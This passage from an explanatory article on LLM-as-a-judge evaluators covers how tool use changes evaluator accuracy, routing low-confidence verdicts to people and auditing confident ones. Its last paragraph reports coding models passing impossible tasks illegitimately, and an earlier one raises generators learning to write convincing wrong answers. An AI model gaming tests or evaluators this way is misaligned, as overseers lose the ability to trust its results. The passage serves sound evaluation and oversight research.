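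An evaluator's F1 score is high only when it recognises most of the successes and accepts few failures. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but only 2 on one kind of database task.

Tools don't make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, while GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with them at low effort. More reasoning didn't reliably close the gap, since GPT-5 mini with tools scored 76.0 at medium effort but 73.8 at high effort. Opus 5.5 could run its own tests on the Django patches but still accepted 45% of the wrong ones at its best setting.

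An earlier study, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), found that tools can sometimes make evaluators less accurate. It tested how well models from the GPT-4 era chose the better of two answers. On hard programming problems, running code raised one evaluator's accuracy from 38% to 72%. Without tools, the evaluators had done worse than chance, apparently because GPT-4 had written the incorrect solutions and they preferred its style. On mathematics, the results were mixed. On easy programming problems, where accuracy was already above 97%, tools lowered it by up to 9%.

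The evaluator still has to choose the right test and interpret the result correctly. Findeis and colleagues examined a sample of 30 errors and found that the system had picked the wrong tool in 9. Running code is therefore most useful when the result is binding and the evaluator is not left to interpret it.

### When to ask a person

A person caught Wahi's empty prompt, and a reviewer's comment contradicted the faulty label that led to the deletion of the tax rules. Nobody can read every output of a large optimisation loop, so *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, recommends sending a case to a person when the evaluator has low confidence in its rating.

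Having people check an evaluator's least confident verdicts works only if the evaluator is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts, 80 of them wrong, and 50 of those errors are among its 200 least confident verdicts. If people check those 200 and correct every error, 30 errors remain in the other 800. Rerunning the evaluator or using a panel may not find them.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) shows that when an evaluator chooses among many answers instead of two, higher confidence doesn't reliably mean less disagreement with people. Earlier methods depended on that relationship to guarantee a chosen level of agreement, letting the evaluator decide only the cases it was confident about. The paper restores the guarantee by splitting the decision into two stages and sending difficult cases to stronger models. However, the guarantee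 covers fixed sets of answers, and a generator that learns to write convincing wrong answers could make the evaluator confident about them too.

People should therefore also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. In the example above, a random sample of 100 from the remaining 800 would contain about four errors, enough to show that confident verdicts need checking too. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops a statistical version of this approach. People rate a carefully chosen subset, and the much cheaper LLM ratings help estimate how people would have rated the rest. The sample has to cover each quality being judged, because an evaluator can be good at judging some qualities but not others. In a study the paper cites, agreement between experts and LLMs on 21 aspects of empathic communication ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

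Another check is to let the generator stop and report that a task needs a person's attention. When Zhong and colleagues gave coding models this option on one set of impossible tasks, the share that GPT-5 passed illegitimately fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's share fell from 49% to 12%. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These are 2025 models, but the result suggests that some bad outputs occur because the loop gives the generator no acceptable way to report that the feedback is wrong.
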